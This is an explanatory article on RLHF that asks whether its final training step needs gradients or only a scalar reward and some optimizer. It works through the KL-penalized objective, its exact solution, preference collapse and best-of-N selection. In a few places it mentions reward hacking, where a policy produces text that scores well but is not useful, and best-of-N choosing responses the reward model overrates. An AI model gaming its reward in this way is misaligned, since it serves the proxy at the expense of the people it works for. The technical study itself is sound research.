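# Does RLHF need gradients, or only a scalar feedback signal and an optimizer?

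## What RLHF is made of, and which part is in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It grew out of work on games and control problems, where a person can often tell which of two attempts is better without being able to write a rule for scoring them. It became widely known when OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Developers usually train a second model on the human judgements to give any answer a numerical score, then adjust the language model until its answers score higher.

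Developers nearly always make that last adjustment by gradient descent. They compute which small change to each weight in the network would improve the objective, then move all the weights a little in those directions. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think the human data, the scoring model and a penalty for straying from the starting point determine the result, so any procedure that raises scores well would work. Others think gradient descent has tendencies of its own that account for much of the good behaviour people credit to RLHF.

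### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. Developers first teach a pretrained model to answer questions by having it imitate written examples. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods ChatGPT largely reused, used roughly 10,000 examples for the imitation step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimization.

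In RLHF, the language model is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for what is being trained. The policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities.

The human data consist of pairs of responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One response drafts a short apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The annotator records only that the first is better.

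Turning such marks into numbers takes a model of how people choose. Suppose that every response has a fixed reward r, that an annotator perceives this reward plus some random noise, and that the annotator picks whichever response seems higher at that moment. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve (the standard Gumbel distribution), independently for each response, the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

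P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If A and B have equal rewards, the chance of preferring A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to every reward leaves it unchanged, and comparisons alone cannot determine an absolute level of quality.

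The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. This training also uses gradient descent, to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

### The objective and its anchor

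With a reward model in hand, the final step has a compact objective:

maximize (expected reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model that RLHF starts from. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over responses y sampled from π, measured in nats. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

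RLHF uses the penalty, or KL anchor, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without it, a policy can learn to produce text that scores well but isn't useful to people, which is known as reward hacking. *Back to Basics* (2024) calls the penalty crucial, on the grounds that optimizing the reward model without it makes the policy less coherent. The penalty has since become less standard. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) lists it as optional, and Lambert reports that many developers who adapted RLHF code to train reasoning models, with rewards that a program can verify, switch it off entirely.

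The common implementation applies the anchor as a correction to the reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the corrected score as r(y) − β(log π(y) − log π_ref(y)). The correction lowers the reward for responses that the policy favours more than the reference does, and raises it for responses that the policy favours less. The objective has a known exact solution, the reference policy reweighted by reward, but computing it would require a sum over every possible response. RLHF therefore needs an optimizer, meaning any procedure that uses scores to find a better policy.

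### How the gradient enters

The standard optimizer is the policy gradient. Fix one prompt and leave the anchor aside for a moment. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

with the sum running over all responses. Only π depends on the weights θ, so the gradient is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). Nobody can evaluate that sum directly, and since the terms carry no probabilities, sampling does not obviously help. The way round is an identity from the chain rule, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which gives

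∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over responses sampled from the policy.

One can estimate the gradient of the expected score by sampling responses from the model, scoring each one, multiplying each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and averaging the products. This method is called the score-function estimator in statistics and REINFORCE in reinforcement learning.

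Suppose a policy chooses between response A, with reward 2, and response B, with reward 1. The policy has a single weight θ and chooses A with probability p = σ(θ). At θ = 0, each response has probability 0.5. The expected reward is then 1.5, and its exact gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(2 − 1) = 0.25.

The gradient can also be estimated from samples. The derivative of log π(A) is 1 − p = 0.5, and that of log π(B) is −p = −0.5. Multiplying by the reward, a draw of A gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 and a draw of B gives 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. Over many draws these average to the exact gradient, 0.25, but any single draw is far off, and a draw of B has the wrong sign. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. With the mean reward of 1.5 as the baseline, A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the noise disappears in this toy case. A step of size 1 then moves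 θ to 0.25 and the probability of A to 0.56.

The anchor takes effect after this first step. With β = 0.5, A's corrected reward falls from 2 to 1.94 and B's rises from 1 to 1.07, because the policy now gives A a higher probability than the reference does. The gap between the two rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.875. Training stops when the gap closes at θ = 2, where A has a probability of 0.88.

### A reward that nobody differentiates

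That calculation used no derivative of the reward. The numbers 2 and 1 could have come from a neural network, a person with a keypad or a program that checks answers, and the update would have been the same. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) notes that the estimator still works when the function being optimized is discontinuous or the random variable is discrete. The discrete case applies here because text is discrete.

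Actual RLHF code follows the same pattern. The appendix to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a setup in which the reward model scores only the finished response, every earlier token gets a reward of zero, and no gradient passes through the advantage (the reward minus the baseline). Standard RLHF therefore already learns from a scalar signal.

RLHF could in principle use the reward model's gradient, since a reward model is a neural network and can be differentiated with respect to its input. But sampling tokens breaks the chain of derivatives between the policy and the reward. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) avoids this break, for a kind of language model that fills in masked positions, by giving the reward model a continuous blend of tokens instead of definite ones. This creates a mismatch between the blend and the text the model finally produces.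 The score-function method avoids that mismatch. *VGAS* (2026), which implements both methods for similar models, notes that the score-function method needs only reward values but has higher variance.

The gradient in RLHF carries information about the policy. The factor ∇log π(y) specifies which way to move each weight to make response y more likely. Backpropagation computes it by running the network forward on the response, then applying the chain rule back through the layers to get the derivatives for all the weights in a single backward pass. Gradient-free methods don't use this information. Evolution strategies, for instance, add random noise to the weights and move them toward whichever noise scored better.

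Two refinements of the plain method dominate in practice. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they arose because the plain method uses each batch of responses for only one update, and because a large step based on a noisy estimate can destroy the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several steps on each batch. It weights every token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the response was written. Once a step has pushed this ratio too far from 1 in the intended direction, the token's gradient becomes zero. A second network, the critic, predicts future reward, and its prediction serves as the baseline.

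Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, then clips as PPO does. This normalization removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 produce the same update as rewards of 200 and 100. GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term, so backpropagation does run through that term, but again only through the policy's own probabilities.

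### Two views, as claims one could test

According to the first view, the optimizer is interchangeable. If the preference data, the reward model and the anchor are held fixed, any two procedures that reach the same reward at the same KL divergence should yield policies that behave alike, on new prompts as well as old ones. Descriptions of RLHF often seem to support this view. Lambert's outline leaves the last step to "an RL optimizer of choice", *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) says that in principle any reinforcement learning algorithm will do, and Zeng and colleagues write the whole method as a short protocol that calls an unspecified "RL trainer". But the algorithms these sources go on to name, such as PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO, are all policy gradient methods, so the descriptions support only the weaker claim that one policy gradient method can be swapped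 for another.

The rival view is that, at equal reward, a policy gradient leaves the model closer to where it began than a gradient-free method would, with less forgetting of earlier abilities and better behavior outside the training prompts. The argument is that many settings of a large network's weights earn the same reward, and the training algorithm affects which one the model ends up with. This effect is usually called implicit bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, lists as one of the field's organizing questions what "implicit preference" a training algorithm imposes on the solutions it could reach.

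Lambert offers some support. He writes that reinforcement learning tends to leave a model's general abilities intact, and he cites Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers ran this stage on mathematics prompts alone and kept its performance across a broad set of tasks. That is one training run, with no gradient-free run for comparison. Lambert also attributes the effect to on-policy training, which means training on responses the model itself has just written. Evolution strategies score the model's own responses too, so if on-policy data is the cause, gradients may contribute little to the effect. A fair test has to separate the effect of gradients from that of on-policy data.

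### Three meanings of "needs gradients"

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "need gradients", which can refer to how the models used in RLHF are made. Gradient descent produces the pretrained policy and normally the reward model as well. Meta pretrained Llama 3 this way on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. Zeng and colleagues describe AdamW, a gradient-based optimizer, as the default for pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment. In this sense, RLHF as people now practise it depends on gradients.

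The phrase can also refer to the policy update alone. In that sense, the question is whether a pretrained model, given a source of scores, must have its weights changed by backpropagation, or changed at all. This is an engineering question that experiments can answer directly. A third sense concerns implicit bias, meaning whether the finished model behaves well because of which solution gradient descent finds among those with equal reward.

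Nearly every available experiment varies only the policy update. The researchers take a model pretrained with gradient descent, score its outputs with a reward model that was usually also trained with gradient descent (or with a program that checks answers), and replace only the final step. A gradient-free success therefore doesn't show whether the pretrained model and the reward model could be built without gradients. It also only partly answers the question of implicit bias, because the starting policy and the reward model still carry whatever bias their own training gave them. If a policy tuned by random search behaves well, pretraining may be the reason. A difference between policies tuned with and without gradients would be more informative, provided the data and the scores were the same.

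Swapping in a gradient-free optimizer can test both views, provided "competent optimizer" is defined independently of the outcome. Otherwise any bad result could be blamed on a poor optimizer, and no result could count against the first view. A reasonable standard is that the replacement reaches the same reward on the training prompts. Falling short of that would show that gradients are efficient, which hardly anyone denies.

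If optimizers that meet the standard are interchangeable, the policies they train should follow the same curve of reward against KL divergence, start reward hacking at about the same distance from the reference policy, and get the same scores on unrelated tasks. The optimizers should differ only in how many responses they sample and how many hours of computing they need. If implicit bias matters, the gradient-free policy should match the reward but differ elsewhere. It would probably drift more for the same gain, because random noise also moves weights that don't affect the reward. It would probably also forget more and behave less predictably on prompts outside the training set.

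A strong KL penalty could hide differences between methods by keeping them all close to the reference policy, so the clearest test is to set β to zero. If only the penalty keeps the policy close, a policy gradient without it should drift as far as any other method. If gradient descent also limits drift, the policy should stay near its starting point even without the penalty. The evidence so far is mixed. The loss of coherence that *Back to Basics* describes fits the first prediction. The reasoning models that developers train with no penalty fit the second, although a reward that a program verifies is also harder to exploit than a learned one.

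## What the objective settles whatever the optimizer

The RLHF objective has a closed-form solution that does not depend on the training method, so every optimizer that reaches it produces the same policy. This is the strongest theoretical argument that the optimizer is interchangeable, but it depends on several conditions, which are easiest to see from the derivation.

### The exact solution

Fix one prompt and consider every possible distribution π over responses. The objective is

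F(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Now take each response's reference probability, multiply it by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this expression into the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel and leaves

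F(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, so training can only change the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only maximum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves it this way, and *EXACT* (2026) derives uniqueness from the objective's strict concavity, which holds for any β above zero.

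Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by the total of 2.15 gives the optimal probabilities.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
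| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, it trades reward against drift from the reference at a different rate on each prompt. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that the optimum's KL divergence from the reference can't exceed the gain in expected reward divided by β. In the example this limit is 0.56 at β = 1, about twice the actual divergence.

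A developer can check whether a run has reached the optimum. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that at the optimum the KL-corrected reward is the same for every response the reference can produce. In the example at β = 1, it is 0.77 for A, B and C. If sampled responses have very different corrected rewards, the optimizer hasn't finished.

The argument also holds approximately when an optimizer falls slightly short of the maximum. At β = 0.5, a policy whose objective value is 0.01 below the maximum has a KL divergence of 0.02 from π*. By Pinsker's inequality, its probability for any set of responses differs from the optimum's by at most 0.1. At β = 0.05, the same shortfall allows a difference of up to 0.32, so optimizers can produce policies that differ more when the KL penalty is weaker.

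### Reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. To make this precise, they assume that no reward is above zero and treat exp(r(y)) as the probability that response y counts as optimal.

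Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the example meet this assumption and leaves the optimum unchanged. The rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Multiplying them by the prior gives 0.08, 0.11 and 0.10, and dividing by the total of 0.29 gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 again. Maximizing the RLHF objective then amounts to variational inference, a standard technique that searches for the distribution closest to a posterior that is too hard to compute directly.

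This reading separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. Korbak and colleagues write, "The choice of posterior is independent of how it is going to be approximated." A system can fail because its target doesn't capture what people want, or because the optimizer doesn't get close enough to the target.

The optimizer need not change any weights. One can sample a response from the reference policy, keep it with probability 0.14, 0.37 or 1 if it is A, B or C respectively, and otherwise sample again. The kept responses follow π* exactly, and each takes about 3.4 samples on average. This is a form of rejection sampling, which Korbak and colleagues list among the methods for sampling from the posterior at generation time. It uses no gradient after pretraining, yet it yields the same policy as a perfect PPO run. It becomes impractical when good responses are rare, because nearly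 every sample is rejected.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that minimizing divergence from a target explains RLHF's success better than maximizing reward does. Reward maximization without the KL term makes a model's text repetitive and less fluent. Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimizes a different divergence and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF's. But that method also uses gradient descent, so the comparison is evidence about the objective and only weak evidence about whether gradients matter.

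Not everyone accepts π* as the right target. In the comments on the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one reader argues that a model should usually give the single output it judges best, and that anyone who wants variety should include it in the reward. Another replies that staying near existing text protects against exploiting bad feedback. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are closer to the Bayesian view in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They count KL-penalized reinforcement learning, along with prompting, among the ways to condition a pretrained model, though they are unsure that this framework suits RLHF. These disagreements are about which policy to aim for, but once developers have fixed the reward and β, the target is the same for every optimizer.

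### When training stops before the optimum

The uniqueness result does not cover policies on the way to π*. Two such policies can have the same reward and the same KL divergence from the reference and still behave differently. In the three-response example, one policy gives A half the time and C the other half. Another gives B about 85% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and C. Both have an expected reward of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.71, while the lowest possible divergence at that reward is 0.24. If two optimizers produce policies with equal reward and KL, the policies are therefore guaranteed to behave the same only if both have reached the lowest KL possible for their reward.

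A reader of the forum version gives a practical reason to expect agreement anyway. If training changes the policy only a little, the reader expects that any method that raises reward and controls the amount of change can work. PPO's limits on each update could then replace the explicit penalty. That prediction may hold in practice, but it doesn't follow from the exact solution.

Gradient ascent can also take extremely long to reach the optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* for REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, on a constructed problem with one prompt and a separate weight for each response. The starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. During training, the expected reward keeps rising, but the probability of the best response falls until it is exponentially small. The gradient then almost vanishes,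 and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty doesn't prevent it.

In a smaller example, expected reward rises while the best response becomes less likely. Let three responses have probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 0.9 and 1, so the expected reward is 0.73. If each response has its own weight, the gradient for that weight is probability × (reward − 0.73). The gradient is 0.119 for the second response but only 0.027 for the best one, because the model rarely produces it. One gradient step of size 1 raises the expected reward to 0.76 but lowers the best response's probability from 0.100 to 0.097.

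Picking the best of many samples avoids this collapse because the samples always come from the starting model. If each sample has a one-in-six chance of being the best response, 25 samples include it about 99% of the time. The theorem gives a case where the choice of optimizer matters and the gradient method does worse. Huang and colleagues expect the same collapse in language models, but the proof covers only the constructed problem.

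They address this by periodically resetting the reference to the latest policy, which also changes the target. If each round reaches its optimum, K rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) K times, which gives the optimum for a penalty of β/K. The number of rounds then determines how far the policy ends up from the original model.

Some training code optimizes a different objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines a popular way of adding the KL penalty to the loss in GRPO, using an estimate known as K3. The estimate has the right average value, but differentiating it gives the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), at each token, whereas the ordinary penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref). If A, B and C are single tokens, this changes the optimum at β = 1 from 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 to 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48. An evolution strategy that subtracts the ordinary penalty from the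 reward would still have the first optimum, so comparing the two methods at the same β would mix a change of objective with a change of optimizer.

### When the network cannot represent the target

The derivation allowed π to be any distribution, but a real policy is limited to distributions the network can produce with some setting of its weights. Korbak and colleagues note that the posterior π* may not be one of these. In that case, the best available policy is one that minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), and there may be more than one.

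Suppose π* gives "yes please" and "no thanks" a probability of 0.49 each, and "yes thanks" and "no please" 0.01 each. A model that samples its two words independently can't match this. If it produces "yes" and "no" equally often, and "please" and "thanks" equally often, half its answers are mismatched. It does better by producing "yes please" or "no thanks" nearly every time, and by symmetry these two policies are equally good. The optimizer's starting point and random noise determine which one it reaches.

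Real language models choose each word based on the earlier ones, so this toy model is far more limited. The problem is more likely to arise when developers freeze most of the network and train a small set of added weights. Even if a network can represent π*, an optimizer can stall at a point where small changes no longer help, because the objective is concave in the response probabilities but generally not in the weights.

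### When β is zero and responses tie

Without the KL term, the objective is linear in the response probabilities, as Cao and colleagues point out, and its maximum typically lies at an extreme where some responses have zero probability. If only one response has the highest reward, the optimum is still unique, and the policy gives that response every time. If several share the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal.

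Developers of reasoning models often train in this setting, with no penalty and a program that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference solves a problem 40% of the time, using many different derivations. Two different policies could then earn a reward of 1 every time. One keeps the correct derivations in their original proportions and drops the failures, which puts it 0.92 nats from the reference. The other always writes the same correct derivation. If the reference produced that derivation once in a thousand tries, this policy is 6.9 nats away.

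Even a very small penalty would break the tie, because π* approaches the policy that keeps the original proportions as β approaches zero. When β is exactly zero, both policies score equally on the objective, so the result depends on the optimizer's implicit bias. Whether policy gradients favour the nearer solution is a central question in the evidence on drift.

### When the prompt is new

The discussion so far covered a single prompt, but the full objective averages over all the training prompts. A policy's responses to any other prompt don't affect the objective's value, so two networks can match π* on every training prompt and still respond differently to a new one.

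Suppose a model has two weights and chooses between two responses. On the training prompt, the log-odds of the first response (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) equal the sum of the weights, and the optimum requires a sum of 2. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 0 and 2 all satisfy this. If a new prompt activates only the first weight, these models choose the first response with probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.50, respectively. The KL penalty doesn't distinguish between them either, because training computes it only on the training prompts. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how models trained with different optimizers behave on new prompts.

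### Preference collapse

When an optimizer does reach π*, the policy has whatever faults π* has. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe one that comes from the KL term. They compare two responses and consider only how the model divides its probability between them. At the optimum, the first response's share is

p_RLHF(y₁) = p_ref(y₁) p_reward(y₁) / [p_ref(y₁) p_reward(y₁) + p_ref(y₂) p_reward(y₂)].

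Here p_ref is the share under the reference policy, and p_reward is the share implied by the rewards divided by β. At β = 1, p_reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers that response, so the trained model reproduces people's preferences only if the reference policy was evenly split.

Suppose 60% of people prefer y₁, but the reference gives it a share of only 10%. At β = 1, multiplying each response's reference share by its preference share gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for y₁ and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the other response. The trained model therefore gives y₁ a share of 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14%, even though most people prefer it. If the reference share is 1%, the final share is 1.5%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, where the model effectively stops producing a response that many people prefer.

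Lowering β weakens the reference's influence, but one value can't suit every pair. In the example, a β of about 0.16 would bring y₁ up to 60%. The same β would produce 93% for a pair with the same human preferences but an evenly split reference. Without the penalty, even a 51% to 49% preference leads to a policy that always gives the majority's choice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse onto few outcomes to maximizing expected reward, which KL regularization only counteracts.

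The extreme case appears to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from models based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference shares were usually close to 0 or 1, while the shares implied by the reward model were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one, whatever its quality.

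The bias remains even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove it, and stopping early only reduces it. A gradient-free optimizer would have the same bias. The rejection sampler described above, which follows π* exactly, would also give y₁ 14% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues then kept PPO as the optimizer and changed the objective. For responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, they replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences. They measured the mismatch as the KL divergence between the trained model's shares and the reward model's, averaged over test prompts. At β = 1, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

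A sizeable mismatch remained in both models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) splits a trained policy's error into a part caused by the objective and a part caused by limited data, limited networks and imperfect optimization. A better optimizer can reduce only the second part. In theory, the new objective removes the KL bias only for responses above a likelihood threshold, so the remaining mismatch could include both kinds of error. The experiment doesn't show how much of it a different optimizer would remove.

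## Keeping the best of many candidates, with no update step

The rejection sampler described earlier samples exactly from the optimal RLHF policy, but it may discard any number of responses before it keeps one. Best-of-N draws a fixed number, N, of responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, without updating the weights.

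The same procedure also works on weights, by making thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, scoring each copy on some problems and keeping the best few. In both cases the scores serve only to choose among finished candidates, and no step computes a direction of improvement. If selection alone can match PPO, the final stage of RLHF doesn't need a gradient.

### The distribution that best-of-N samples from

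Best-of-N changes no weights, but its outputs follow a probability distribution that we can compare with a trained policy's. In the earlier example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four samples are A, which happens with probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. It returns A or B if none of the samples is C, which happens with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. B's probability is therefore 0.53, and C's is the remaining 0.34.

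Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-N returns response y with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

where F(y) is the chance that a single reference sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower.

This distribution differs from the RLHF optimum π*. In the example, best-of-4 has an expected reward of 1.21 and a KL divergence of 0.52 from the reference. The lowest divergence at which any policy can achieve that reward is 0.47. The policy that does so is the optimum for β ≈ 0.8, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.37 and 0.42. Best-of-4 therefore achieves the same reward with only slightly more divergence, but its most likely response is B rather than C. Beirami and colleagues find the same pattern in another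 three-outcome example, where the two kinds of policy can differ considerably but have nearly the same curve of win rate against KL.

Best-of-N also uses only the order of the rewards. If C's reward rose from 2 to 20, best-of-4 would return C as often as before, but the optimum at β = 0.8 would give C almost all the probability. Ignoring the size of rewards can help when the reward model ranks responses well but exaggerates the gaps between them.

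### The KL formula, and why it is an upper bound

For years researchers placed best-of-N on plots of reward against KL by means of a simple formula:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, about 1.8 for N = 16, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

The formula can be derived by ranking every response the reference could give by its reward. Let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If each response is very improbable, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single sample. For the best of N samples, u is the largest of N such numbers and has density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(N u^(N−1)) under that density, or ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

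The derivation fails when a single response has non-negligible probability. A response with probability 0.3 occupies an interval of the ranking, and every u in that interval corresponds to the same text. Merging these positions can only lower the KL divergence, so the true divergence never exceeds the formula's value and may be far below it. Beirami and colleagues prove this bound and illustrate it with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even with a large N, the policy can at most return the better output every time, so its KL divergence from the reference never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.8 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N.

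They also show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 16 and a δ of one in 50,000, the error is less than 0.01 nats. A page of prose easily meets this condition, but a short factual answer does not. When the researchers tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as one asking for the capital of France, the formula clearly overestimated the KL even at about 20 samples. Plots that rely on the formula therefore understate how well best-of-N performs, because its actual KL is no higher than the plotted value.

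The win rate has a similar bound. Suppose we use the reward model to compare the best-of-N output with one ordinary sample from the reference. Best-of-N draws N of the N + 1 samples, so it has the top-scoring one with probability N/(N + 1), or 94% for N = 16. Ties can only lower this figure. The same reward model is used to select the output and to decide the winner, and people may disagree with its scores.

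Another selection rule is to keep sampling until a response passes a reward threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. It gets more reward than best-of-N from the same amount of computing, but less at the same KL divergence. If one response in 16 passes, rewind-and-repeat takes 16 samples on average and gives a win rate of 97% at a KL divergence of ln 16 = 2.8 nats. Best-of-N needs about 43 samples to reach that divergence, but its win rate there is nearly 98%.

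### An early comparison with PPO

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used human judges to compare best-of-N directly with reinforcement learning. They taught GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with references. Their starting policy imitated people who had done the task in the same text-based browser. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons and optimized against it with either PPO, using a KL penalty at each token, or best-of-64, which required no further training.

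People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting policy's answers 68% of the time, and they preferred the PPO model's answers to the starting policy's 58% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these rates correspond to reward gains of 0.75 and 0.32, so the gain from selection was more than twice the gain from PPO with the same reward model.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better than PPO, most of which concern the experimental setup more than the optimizer. Best-of-64 used far more computing per question. Browsing is unpredictable, and 64 attempts could visit many more websites, which let the reward model choose among them in hindsight. The reward model had learned mainly from answers by imitation-trained and best-of-N policies, which may have made it harder for best-of-64 to exploit than for PPO. PPO also needs careful tuning, while best-of-N needs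 hardly any. The comparison shows that people can prefer answers from a method without gradients to PPO's, but not that they would if both methods used equal computing.

In the same work, tuning the length of the imitation training and the randomness of sampling closed much of the gap that the researchers had first seen between the starting policy and PPO. Applying best-of-N to the PPO model gave little benefit over applying it to the starting policy, possibly because PPO makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers to choose from. The final WebGPT system did not use PPO, and people preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

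### What selection costs, and what it cannot reach

PPO optimizes once, during training, whereas best-of-N must generate and score N responses for every query. Because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, and moving 10 nats from the reference model would take around 60,000 per query. Beirami and colleagues argue that good trade-offs are available with fewer than 1,000, and that choosing the best continuation block by block needs only about a tenth as many. Nakano and colleagues found that for a fixed computing budget, a moderate amount of selection usually works best. In their tests, 4 samples suited a model with 760 million weights and 64 suited one with 175 billion.

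Developers can avoid generating N candidates for every prompt in use by training a model to imitate its own best-of-N outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2. This training stores the improvement in the model's weights, but it uses gradient descent, so the method is no longer gradient-free.

More fundamentally, best-of-N can only return what the reference already produces. If the reference gives a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, 64 samples contain one about 6% of the time. Beirami and colleagues construct a case with five possible outputs, where the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. As N grows, the policy soon settles on the second-best output, about 1.4 nats from the reference, and hardly changes again until N approaches 10,000. A policy gradient can in principle escape this limit because it samples from the updated model after each step, so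 it can make a rare success more common and then build on it. But it can also lose the best response along the way, as in the constructed problem of Huang and colleagues.

More samples also give the reward model more chances to be wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in a constructed worst case, best-of-N's true reward falls short of a comparison policy's by at least

0.95 × √(N ε² / 32),

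where ε is the reward model's typical error on responses from the reference. For ε = 0.1 the expression is 0.13 at N = 64 and 0.27 at N = 256.

The square root arises because a reward model can be accurate on average and still greatly overrate a rare response, which best-of-N may then find and select. Suppose the reward model is wrong about only one bad response, which the reference produces with probability 3/N. The model can overrate that response by ε√(N/3) without its average squared error exceeding ε². N samples include the response about 95% of the time, and when they do, best-of-N picks it.

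### Guessing weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, find that after pretraining, many small random changes to a large model's weights improve its performance on a given task. Guessing weights at random was long considered unworkable, and setting all of a language model's billions of weights this way does produce gibberish.

They measure this with a quantity called solution density. Let θ be the pretrained weights and s(θ) the model's score on a task. Add independent Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every weight. The solution density at margin m is the probability that the score rises by at least m:

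δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ].

If 30 of 1,000 noisy copies beat the original by 5 points or more, the estimated density at that margin is 3%.

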